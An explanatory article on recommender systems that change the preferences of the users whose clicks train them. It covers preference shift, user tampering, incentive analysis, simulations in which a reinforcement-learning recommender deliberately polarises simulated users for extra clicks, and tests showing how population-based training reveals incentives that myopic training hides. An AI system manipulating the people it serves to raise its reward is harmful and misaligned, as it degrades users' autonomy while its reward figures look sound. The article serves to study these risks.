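# Recommender systems that shift the preferences of the users whose feedback trains them

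## What does it mean for a recommender to shift the preferences it learns from?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as songs, news stories or films, to show a person from a catalogue too large to browse. Engineers train these systems on records of what people clicked, played or skipped after earlier suggestions, so the training data comes from the same people the system acts on. If a month of suggestions makes someone keener on true-crime podcasts than they would otherwise have been, the next batch of data will reflect that shift in preference.

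For a long time researchers treated recommendation as a problem of filtering information. *Social Physics* (2026) also asks how recommendation changes, over time, the preferences and behavioural data on which later recommendations depend. Outside influences on taste existed before recommenders, and in *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) mention the librarian, the friend with an album to lend and the television advertisement. They argue that recommenders magnify several features of such influence, including its speed and the trace it leaves, since platforms record both the suggestion and the response and can retrain on both with little human oversight.

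### Once round the loop

Yandex Music, a subscription streaming service, is an unusually clear example. On smart speakers, its My Vibe stream starts without the listener naming an artist, a genre or a mood, so the software chooses everything. The listener lets a track play, skips it or likes it. The service logs that response, groups it with others from the same session over a 15-minute window, and feeds it into continuous model training. New model weights reach the live service every ten minutes. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) gives a median delay of 45 minutes between a listener's action and an updated model, so by the end of a long dinner, the model choosing the music has already trained on the diners' responses to the tracks played at the start.

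Most services show a list of items, or slate, and let the user pick. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) formalize this cycle in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. At step $t$ the user sees a slate $s_t$ and chooses an item $x_t$. The recommender policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns the record of slates and choices so far into the next slate. The user's preferences are a list of numbers, $u_t$, and the value of an item to the user is the product $u_t^{\top} x_t$, which is large when the item's features match the user's tastes. These preferences are part of the user's internal state, which can change after every slate. No one can observe this state, so researchers have to infer $u_t$ from choices, using an assumption about how preferences produce choices.

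A click can alter the next set of recommendations in two ways. The policy takes the user's history as input, so a new click changes that input immediately, even without retraining. Retraining then changes the policy itself, including for other users, because the model pools everyone's data. Engineers have a good reason to retrain. *TransAct* (2023), which describes a model in use at Pinterest, explains that a recommender's performance can degrade as users' behaviour and preferences change. The recommender itself may cause some of that change, although the paper's explanation treats it as external.

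Looking at the loop only once can also be misleading. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated it with purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 Last.fm users. Simulated users take an item from the recommended list with a fixed probability and otherwise choose from items they already know of, and the recommender retrains at regular intervals. When the researchers compared end points, heavier reliance on recommendations could appear to make each person's consumption more varied. But when they held reliance fixed and followed the same users through time, variety fell under every recommender they tried. They measured only what simulated users consumed, so the result doesn't show whether anyone's tastes had narrowed.

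### Engagement as a stand-in

A company may want revenue, or contented users who come back next year, but neither goal helps a program decide which post to show one person at a given moment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives this as the reason recommenders try to maximise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes and watch time. Unlike long-term satisfaction, engagement provides feedback on every item.

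In practice the measure usually combines several signals. For each post, the model behind X's "For You" feed predicts the probability of about fifteen user actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author (X, 2026). The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. The choice of signals matters a lot. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to expected watch time.

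Engagement is a reasonable but rough measure of what users value. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, notes that engagement correlates with whether customers stay. But *Retentive Relevance* (2025) found that one survey question, asking how likely people were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, predicted next-day return better than the usual engagement signals. Meta has surveyed users of Facebook Reels for similar reasons. According to company figures reported by Social Media Today, its recommendations had reached only 48.3% alignment with people's true interests before it introduced the surveys.

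Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the gap between what people do and what they want with a bowl of potato chips. A host sees a guest empty the bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills it, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. In the paper's model, a person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person moves on to the next item automatically; otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. A long session can then mean either that the content is good or that the reflective self seldom gets to decide. A platform cannot tell which from session length alone, so it can go wrong even if it wants its users to be happy.

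This problem differs from preference shift, though people often confuse the two. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users' preferences conflict but stay fixed, and engagement is still misleading. Even if a platform's engagement figures tracked current preferences perfectly, its objective would place no value on keeping those preferences unchanged. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

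### Reward now and reward later

Engineers can train a recommender to care only about the response to the present slate. Researchers call such a system myopic. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise reward summed over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the standard ingredients: a state (typically a summary of recent responses), an action (the item or items recommended), a reward (clicks or likes), a rule for how states follow one another, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that fixes how much future rewards count. The quantity to maximise is

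$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

When $\gamma = 0$, every term after the first is zero and the system is myopic. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, a click next month counts for almost as much as a click now. The optimisation horizon is the number of steps that count in training.

Suppose a user clicks on half of the cooking videos they see and, at first, 40% of the chess videos, but each chess video raises the chance of a click on the next one by five percentage points, up to a ceiling of 80%. A myopic system with accurate estimates shows cooking every time and can expect 5 clicks from ten videos. A system that shows chess every time does worse at first but can expect 6.2 clicks over the ten. Training over a ten-step horizon with no discounting therefore favours chess, even if nothing in the procedure represents a taste for chess.

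A myopic recommender is not rewarded for later clicks that it gains by changing a user's preferences. It may still change those preferences, since a user who watches only cooking videos for a year may end up with different tastes.

### From shifted data to tampering

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a learning system receives, caused by the system's own outputs. A crash-prediction model trained on summer driving will receive different data when it snows, but that shift is not auto-induced because the model did not cause the snow.

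A recommender can shift the preferences it learns from by changing who uses it or by changing what its users click on. Suppose a news site's recommender puts inflammatory stories at the top of the page. Half the readers are partisans, who click on 60% of what they see, and half are moderates, who click on 30%, so the overall click rate is 45%. If half of the moderates get fed up and leave, the rate rises to 50%, although no reader has changed. Statisticians call this change in the mix of users, $P(x)$, covariate shift. Suppose instead that everyone stays and steady exposure raises the moderates' click rate to 40%. This is concept shift, a change in what a given kind of user clicks on, $P(y \mid x)$. The overall rate is again 50%, so the click rate alone would show the same improvement in both cases. The figures are invented, but Krueger and colleagues cite research behind each mechanism.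 Readers select outlets that suit them, and exposure to a false story makes it seem more accurate, which presumably makes similar stories more attractive later.

Neither form is bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. Drivers brake and the predicted crash does not happen, so the system has changed its own data, just as its designers hoped. Krueger and colleagues also say they do not want to prevent preference changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A critic of a recommender therefore has to show more than that its users have changed.

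Induced preference shift includes only the changes in a user's preferences that the recommender policy caused. It makes sense only as a comparison between the preferences a user would have after a month under one policy and those the same user would have after the same month under another. Carroll and colleagues hold that any policy will have some influence, so there is no neutral feed to use as a baseline, and choosing one is itself a problem.

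User tampering, which is narrower still, means changing a user's preferences or opinions as a means to more long-term engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans make "as a means" precise by comparing the policy that training produced with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users later wanted. If the two policies would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the recommender "exploits" user tampering. This test is broad. A music service that had learned to limit how often it plays a favourite song, because listeners tire of constant repetition, would arguably meet it, though few people would call that manipulation.

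Every case of user tampering involves an induced preference shift, and every induced preference shift that shows up in behaviour is an auto-induced distributional shift, but neither statement holds in reverse. If a music service plays so much jazz that the metal fans cancel, the distribution of its data shifts, although nobody's taste has changed. If a listener warms to jazz because the service happened to play some, the service has induced a preference shift. This is user tampering if training led the service to play jazz because people who come to love jazz skip fewer tracks afterwards.

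### Russell's claim, and the three claims inside it

The popular version of this debate comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote about social media algorithms that maximise click-through in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell argued that the way for such an algorithm to succeed is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they already like to click on. Once the system can predict what someone will click, it can keep supplying it. Russell added that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, and he named the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

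The argument needs a small correction, because a user who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. A system that maximises clicks benefits from users for whom it can reliably find something to click on.

A larger difficulty is that Russell described all this as having already happened. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a blog post of April 2021, Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that changing people is hard, and that any gain from doing so would probably be obscured by noise and by the much easier gain from showing people what they already like. Russell's later work is more cautious. The 2022 paper he co-wrote with Carroll and colleagues acknowledges that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence on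 preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one.

Influence is the claim that what a feed shows people changes what they think or want. Experiments on users can test this claim. It could be true of a feed that involved no learning, as it is of television. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, judge that such effects probably exist but may be small and depend on context. They add that the algorithm directly determines only one link in the loop, from what people engage with to what they see. Human psychology and the rest of society govern how people respond.

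The incentive claim is that the training objective rewards this kind of influence. It concerns the objective and how users respond, so a researcher can examine it in a formal model without access to a platform. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" whenever the behaviour would improve measured performance, as showing chess did in the ten-video example.

Learned strategy is the claim that a deployed system has learned to influence users because doing so raises its reward. Krueger and colleagues would say that such a system "pursues" the incentive. A system can fail to pursue an incentive that is present because its training may be myopic, its model may be too weak, or it may be too hard to predict which recommendations will change users. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly distinguish tampering that a system could learn from tampering that its policy exploits.

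Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A feed could make its users angrier by accident or because training pushed it towards doing so, and the effects on users could be identical. An experiment on those users would not distinguish the two cases, and removing the incentive to make users angrier would not help if the effect was accidental.

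## Why would maximising engagement teach a system to change its users?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example of a system with one user, Bob. At each step, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps or restores his natural outlook. With his natural outlook, Bob gives a reward of −100 to showing him conspiracy theories and 10 to doing nothing. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives 100 to showing him conspiracy theories and −100 to doing nothing.

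Each step's value is the rating Bob gives it at the time. The first batch of conspiracy theories therefore counts as −100, because Bob still has his natural outlook when he rates it, and every later batch counts as +100.

| Steps that count | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

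Leaving Bob alone yields more reward over one or two steps, but over three or more, converting him yields more than leaving him alone or any mixture of the two. If Bob objected ten times as strongly at the start, so that the first step lost 1,000 in reward, converting him would still yield more over thirteen or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the changed user yields a higher average reward per step than the unchanged user ever could, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to change the user.

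The model behind the example is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the usual setting for reinforcement learning, has a single reward function and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. A DR-MDP has a whole family of reward functions, written $R_\theta$, one for each cognitive state $\theta$ that the person might be in. Cognitive state is a wider idea than preference, since it includes beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how someone would rate an outcome. The transition function covers the person as well as the world:

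$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

So an action $a_t$ can affect what happens next and also how the person will rate it.

The model leaves open which cognitive state should score each step. If Bob's natural outlook scored all three steps in the table, converting him would total −300 against 30 for doing nothing, and the incentive would disappear. The table uses what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward, in which the person's cognitive state at each step scores that step:

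$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Here $H$ is the optimisation horizon. With some simplification, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning follows the same rule, whether or not its engineers think of it this way. Its reward at step $t$ is a click or other sign of engagement from the user as they are at step $t$. Maximising the total reward means taking account of whatever affects later clicks, including changes in the user.

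One objection is that the result depends on numbers the researchers made up. Carroll and colleagues answer that a person in each state might plausibly report these values if asked. A better objection is that if Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 ought to grow with the number of years he would spend as one. But then the converted Bob could raise his own figures in response, and the increases would never end. Adding the figures also assumes that a point of reward means the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers dispute.

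These are good reasons to doubt that the total measures what is good for Bob, but the incentive remains because a recommender trained on engagement still adds up the clicks. Counting clicks may even strengthen the incentive. Unless Bob blocks the account or reports the post, his horror at a conspiracy video is recorded as a missed click, which scores zero rather than −100. The system then loses only the clicks it could have got by showing him something else while converting him.

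A change that many people would welcome can have the same reward figures. In another of the paper's examples, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once she is energised. The two examples are mathematically identical, so we cannot tell from the reward figures alone whether a change is manipulation or help.

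### The path through the user

The example of Bob is greatly simplified, since one action changes him completely and the model explicitly includes his cognitive state. Kasirzadeh and Evans start from something closer to a working recommender, which has only a record of users' clicks. They analyse it with a causal influence diagram, a method taken from *Agent Incentives* (2021) by Everitt and colleagues.

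Such a diagram has nodes for the system's decisions, for variables in the world and for rewards. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another or, if it points to a decision, that the system has that information when it decides. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. In the recommender example in *Agent Incentives*, the choice of posts affects the user's opinions, and those opinions affect clicks, so there is such an incentive on them. The user's earlier opinions also affect clicks, but there is no such incentive on them because the system cannot change them.

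The formal definition goes further than tracing arrows. For a decision $D$, a variable $X$ and total reward $\mathcal{U}$, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for some decision $d$ and every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq 0$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is the information available at the time. The term $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the reward when $X$ takes the value it would have had under decision $d$, while everything else follows from the decision the system actually made. If that differs from the ordinary reward on average, controlling $X$ is a way of getting reward. *Agent Incentives* proves, for a system that makes a single decision, that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path runs from the decision through $X$ to a reward. Whether the incentive is really there depends on the numbers behind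 the arrows.

Kasirzadeh and Evans apply the idea to a recommender that makes many decisions in a row. In their simplest diagram, the recommendation $A_x$ changes the record of the user's behaviour, $S_{x+1}$, from which the system calculates its reward, $R_x$. They give the example of two students who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but the first is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable, $\theta^T$, for the user's actual interests. (Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably.) What people read can change their interests, so the diagram also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the next value of $\theta^T$.

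That creates a new route to reward. Designers intend the system to use the route on the first line below, but the one on the second also leads to clicks:

$$A_x \rightarrow S_{x+1} \rightarrow R_x$$

$$A_x \rightarrow \theta^T_{x+1} \rightarrow S_{x+2} \rightarrow R_{x+1}$$

A recommendation can produce clicks in two ways. The user may click on it, or it may change the user's preferences so that they click on a later recommendation. The system doesn't have to represent preferences for the second to happen, because training favours whatever sequences of recommendations tend to come before a run of clicks.

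The second route exists wherever recommendations have any effect on preferences and preferences have any effect on clicks, which must be nearly everywhere. But the diagram has no numbers on its arrows, so it can't show whether this route adds a great many clicks or almost none.

### Learnable and exploited

Kasirzadeh and Evans address part of this by distinguishing an instrumental control incentive, which in their usage is just the path, from an instrumental goal. A system has an instrumental goal to change a user's preferences in some way if it can do so and the change would raise its expected reward. They call user tampering "learnable" for a recommender when the recommender has such a goal for the user's hidden preferences at some step. Learnability in this sense corresponds to the incentive claim.

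By their test, tampering is "exploited" if the trained policy $\pi$ ever differs from $\pi'$, the policy that the same training would produce if recommendations didn't change preferences. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a similar counterfactual, treating a recommender's influence as goal-directed if the recommender would adapt its behaviour when people responded differently to that influence.

Carroll and colleagues use the word "incentive" more broadly. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This includes side effects. For example, if a designer rewarded a recommender purely for being random, the stream of random videos might still change people's tastes. If it did, the objective would create an incentive for influence, but not an instrumental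 control incentive, because changing people's tastes doesn't increase the reward.

Only the narrower sense matters for user tampering. Shifts in preference are poor evidence of tampering, even in a simulation. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reports experiments in which users' preferences drifted faster when they saw the same topic more often, whether or not the system had an incentive to control those preferences. An accurate recommender repeats topics in this way, so it can speed up the drift without such an incentive.

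### Changing the customer or changing the pay

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it transition tampering when a recommender changes its users. They argue that the recommender is not tampering with its own reward, although users can seem to be part of the reward function because their clicks determine whether a recommendation is rewarded.

A salesperson who works on commission could earn more by altering the payroll software so that every sale pays double, or by getting her customers into a habit that makes them buy more. Altering the software changes how sales turn into pay, while working on the customers changes how many sales she makes under the same pay rule.

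In the standard account of reward-function tampering, a system cannot change the reward parameters its designers intended, but it works from an estimate of them. Its actions can push that estimate towards values under which its behaviour scores too highly. A recommender's reward function is usually a fixed rule, such as one point per click, with no hidden parameters to estimate. The user's preferences are instead part of the transition function, which determines how likely a recommendation is to produce a click. Recommendations can change those preferences, and most recommenders do not explicitly estimate them.

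A recommender that tampers with its users still measures its reward correctly. The clicks are real, so an engineer who audited the reward calculation would find nothing wrong. For much the same reason, most remedies for reward tampering do not work against user tampering.

The DR-MDP is consistent with this, even though it attaches $\theta$ to the reward function. $R_\theta$ in that model is how a person rates an outcome, while the reward in Kasirzadeh and Evans's model is the rule the software uses to count clicks. A modeller can include the person's cognitive state in the state of the world and keep a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle whose ratings the system ought to maximise, and at best adopts the real-time reward without argument.

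### Thirty articles and five users

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a small simulation to see whether a learning algorithm would find the route through the user. In each session the system recommends 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Training uses five simulated users, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
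|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

These probabilities are the users' preferences, and they change only when a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the other side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, whether or not they click on the article. The reverse happens when right-wing users see left-wing articles, and the centrist's preferences don't change. The text of the paper caps click probabilities at 0.75 so that nobody ends up clicking on every article from their own side, but the formula in its appendix has a cap of 1.0.

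The system has no direct information about which user it has been given. It has only six counts, which record how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. Each click earns one point, and with a discount factor of 0.999, a click on the thirtieth article is worth about 97% as much as a click on the first.

The algorithm is tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and revises it through trial and error. Commercial systems are more likely to use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler version because it provably converges towards the optimal policy, whereas a deep version might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward. The choice makes sense, but it makes the experiment a better test of which policy earns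 the most reward in this small world than of what a commercial system would learn.

After training, they ran 10,000 evaluation sessions with each of the five users. The policy showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which was enough to identify them. During the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they clicked on these only one time in ten. For the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

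Showing a strong-left user right-wing articles first can increase total clicks, as a rough calculation illustrates. The paper specifies only that the polarisation factor averages more than 1, so this example assumes that each right-wing article makes the user 5% more likely to click on left-wing ones. Eight right-wing articles would raise that probability from 0.40 to about 0.59. Those eight followed by 22 left-wing articles would produce roughly 13.8 clicks, compared with 12 from 30 left-wing articles without polarisation.

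The policy treated the centrist differently. No recommendation could change this user's preferences, and the policy recommended content that matched them throughout. This is useful evidence because the policy had to identify centrists from their clicks alone. If it had been pushing every user towards one side, or mixing sources regardless of the user, the centrist's sessions should have shown it.

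Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train the comparison policy $\pi'$ that their definition of exploitation requires. That hardly matters here, because if recommendations could not change users, a system that had already identified a left-wing user would have no reason to fill a quarter of the session with articles that user mostly ignores.

They also tested the policy on four users not used in training, two of them more extreme than any of the original five and two with little interest in centrist articles. The same three phases appeared. However, these users polarised by the same rule as the original five, so the test shows that the strategy carries over to new starting preferences but does not show whether it would work on people who respond to articles differently.

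### How much did tampering earn?

The tampering seems to have added little reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that picks articles at random for the first third of the session, then sticks with whichever source has done best so far. The baseline earned similar cumulative reward without deliberately tampering.

They take this as a reason for more concern, because the system kept learning the tampering policy when they retrained it, even though a policy without deliberate tampering performed almost as well. Their concern is reasonable for an algorithm that eventually finds the optimum. The result is less worrying for a commercial recommender with noisy data and millions of items, which could easily miss such a small advantage.

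The baseline is also an imperfect comparison. While choosing at random, it shows a left-wing user about three right-wing articles, which accidentally polarises that user slightly and leads to extra clicks. Running $\pi'$ on the same users would have shown how much deliberate tampering added.

### Was the result built in?

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation effect into their simulation, so a critic could object that the system could only find what they had put there. They reply that they wanted to test whether a recommender would make use of the fact that users can become polarised, not to model polarisation in detail. They based the effect on published research in which seeing a lot of content from the other side often made people more polarised.

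The reply succeeds if the claim is conditional: if users respond as the researchers assumed, reinforcement learning on engagement can learn to exploit it. The researchers wrote a rule for how users change and a reward for clicks, and included no goal of polarising anyone in either. The algorithm still learned to give up clicks for several steps to get more later, through a variable it had no direct information about.

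The result depends heavily on the assumption that users respond like this, which may not be true. If right-wing articles made left-wing users less keen on left-wing articles, or had no effect on them, the middle phase would make no sense. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis that builds on this simulation, cites two findings that seem to conflict. A 2018 study by Bail and colleagues found that exposure to opposing views moved people's political positions further apart, while a 2021 experiment by Levy found that it reduced people's hostility towards the other side. Sparr suggests that both can be right, since positions and hostility are different things. The simulation, however, depends on users' readiness to click on their own side's articles, which is different from both.

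The simulated users also never close the app, even after a long run of articles they dislike, whereas the users in Sparr's simulation can leave. His users hold a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and the effect of an article depends on its distance $d$ from that position. The basic change is proportional to $d(1-d^2)$, so an article less than one unit away draws the user towards it and a more distant one pushes the user away. Sparr designed rewards for steering opinion because he was mainly asking whether a platform could do so deliberately, rather than whether a system would polarise people only because that gets more clicks.

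### When opinions attract

*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) offers an independent check, because its simulated users' opinions never move away from opposing views. Each user's opinion is a number between 0 and 1 that moves towards the opinions of the people they listen to and whatever the recommender shows, but is also pulled back towards their original opinion. Users engage most with items close to what they already think.

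The researchers compared two recommenders on 1,000 random networks of 20 users. One is short-sighted and recommends whatever matches the users' current average opinion. The other plans 50 steps ahead, with perfect predictions of how opinions will change, including in response to its own recommendations. The planner did better every time, but only by a small margin, which suggests that changing people does not raise engagement much. The two recommenders also shifted opinions by similar amounts. In the most sparsely connected networks, the average user ended up only 0.5% away from where they would have been without a recommender, but some people moved much further, even when the recommender had no foresight. The largest individual shift was 92.5% under the planner and 91.6% under the short-sighted recommender.

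Planning mattered far more in a case that Sprenger and colleagues constructed by hand. In a network of six users, five had opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 and were easy to influence. The sixth was a radical whose opinion was fixed at 0 and whom the others ignored. The planner's final mismatch between recommendations and opinions was 57% lower than the short-sighted recommender's, and the planner shifted opinions by 24.9% more on average. Because the radical could not move, the planner did better by bringing the others closer to the radical, so that one item could suit all six users.

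That strategy depends on the recommender having to show everyone the same item, as a television channel does. A personalised feed could show the radical one item and everyone else another. Sprenger and colleagues also doubt that a real platform could achieve the planner's gains, because it would have to know how stubborn each user is. Their results still weaken any simple generalisation from Kasirzadeh and Evans. The recommenders in both studies are rewarded for engagement over many steps, but how much they gain by changing people ranges from slight to large, depending on who the users are and what the system can show them.

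### Towards more realistic users

Kasirzadeh and Evans listed what a better simulation would need, including more sources, longer sessions, more complicated users whose preferences also change for outside reasons, and deep Q-learning. Work from 2025 and 2026 is more realistic in some respects but does not repeat their experiment.

One improvement to earlier models is to let users resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) considers someone who starts out firmly against an issue, at −1, and whose feed keeps showing articles in favour of it, at +1. If this person always clicks, as passive users in earlier models do, their opinion settles at a weighted average of the two positions, which is 0 if the weights are equal. A user who clicks less and less over time eventually returns to −1, and one who adjusts their clicking to how far they have drifted can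 keep the drift within a chosen limit. A recommender would gain less from trying to change users like these, and might lose clicks.

Other researchers calculate the best policy directly instead of training a system to find it. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) gives the platform an objective with adjustable weights for engagement, stable preferences, polarisation and diversity across users. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, use how close a suggestion is to the user's current opinion as a proxy for engagement. Such calculations can show what an objective rewards, given a model of how opinions move, but not whether a recommender that starts with only click data would discover the same policy.

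Simulations with language models have more lifelike users, which read posts and reply in ordinary text. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes several that researchers used to compare recommendation algorithms or test changes to a platform. These simulations can show how a given algorithm affects simulated users' opinions. Testing whether a recommender learns to influence users would also require training it on those users' responses over many steps. Even with more realistic users, the results would still depend on the simulation's assumptions. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that modelling choices strongly affect what such simulations find.

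*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) probably comes closest to providing a suitable test bed. Its simulated user is a model that predicts engagement from a person's history. When the researchers changed old five-star ratings to one star, the predicted engagement changed accordingly. They also let recommenders, including one trained by reinforcement learning, interact with this simulated user for ten turns and compared cumulative rewards. A higher total could come from understanding the user better or from changing what the user responds to, and we can't tell which from the total alone. Retraining the same recommender in a version of the simulator where recommendations don't change preferences would supply the missing $\pi'$.

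## Does making the system short-sighted prevent the shift?

In the example of Bob, a system that counts only one step does not show him conspiracy theories, because the first batch reduces its reward by 100 and the gains come later. Making a recommender myopic in this way looks like a simple remedy, because engineers would only have to set $\gamma$ to zero. They would not have to work out which changes in users are harmful, since the system would gain nothing from causing any of them.

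Krueger and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 and found that myopia is harder to guarantee than it looks.

### Present but hidden

Myopic training does not remove the incentive to change users. At best, it hides the incentive from the learner. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "revealed" to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour it rewards more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. They distinguish this from whether the incentive is present and whether the learner pursues it.

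Suppose a news site's partisan readers are easier to predict than its moderates. Driving the moderates away would make the recommender more accurate, so there is an incentive to do it. That incentive stays hidden if training never connects today's recommendations with tomorrow's readership, but another training method might make the connection and reveal it.

A recommender may leave its users' preferences unchanged because its training hides the incentive to shift them, or because it is too weak to act on that incentive. In the second case, a better model could start shifting preferences even with the same objective. To distinguish the two cases, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", which are tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

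### Two tests of short-sightedness

The first test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, v)$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$, and $s$ is a hidden state that equals 0 or 1. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner's second prediction is above 0.5, $s$ becomes 0 at the next step. The first number then has no variance, so it is certain to be zero.

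The learner's loss is its squared error. If $\sigma^2 = 1$, predicting zero for both numbers gives an expected error of 1 + 1 = 2 whenever $s = 1$. Keeping the second prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected error on the second number to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total is about 1.25. A learner can therefore do better over time by deliberately predicting the second number badly, because this makes the first number easier to predict. Since the benefit comes one step later, a myopic learner should predict zero for both.

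The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now than cooperating, but it lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperation is like giving up a click today so that the user clicks more tomorrow. A myopic learner should defect, so in this test defection counts as a pass and cooperation as a failure.

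Ordinary learning algorithms almost never acted on the hidden incentive in either test. Krueger and colleagues used gradient descent for the prediction task and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, with $\gamma = 0$ for the dilemma.

### What an outer loop can reveal

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it compares the learners, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best-performing 20%, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. This comparison and copying forms an outer loop around each learner's ordinary training, the inner loop.

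In the dilemma, each learner's own training still counted only the present reward. The outer loop also used only the reward on the last step of each interval, but that reward depended on the learner's earlier moves. A learner that had cooperated throughout earned 0, and one that had defected throughout earned −1/2. The outer loop therefore tended to copy cooperators, even though their own training gave them no signal that cooperating raised later rewards.

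Learners often failed both tests when populations were large and intervals were short. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

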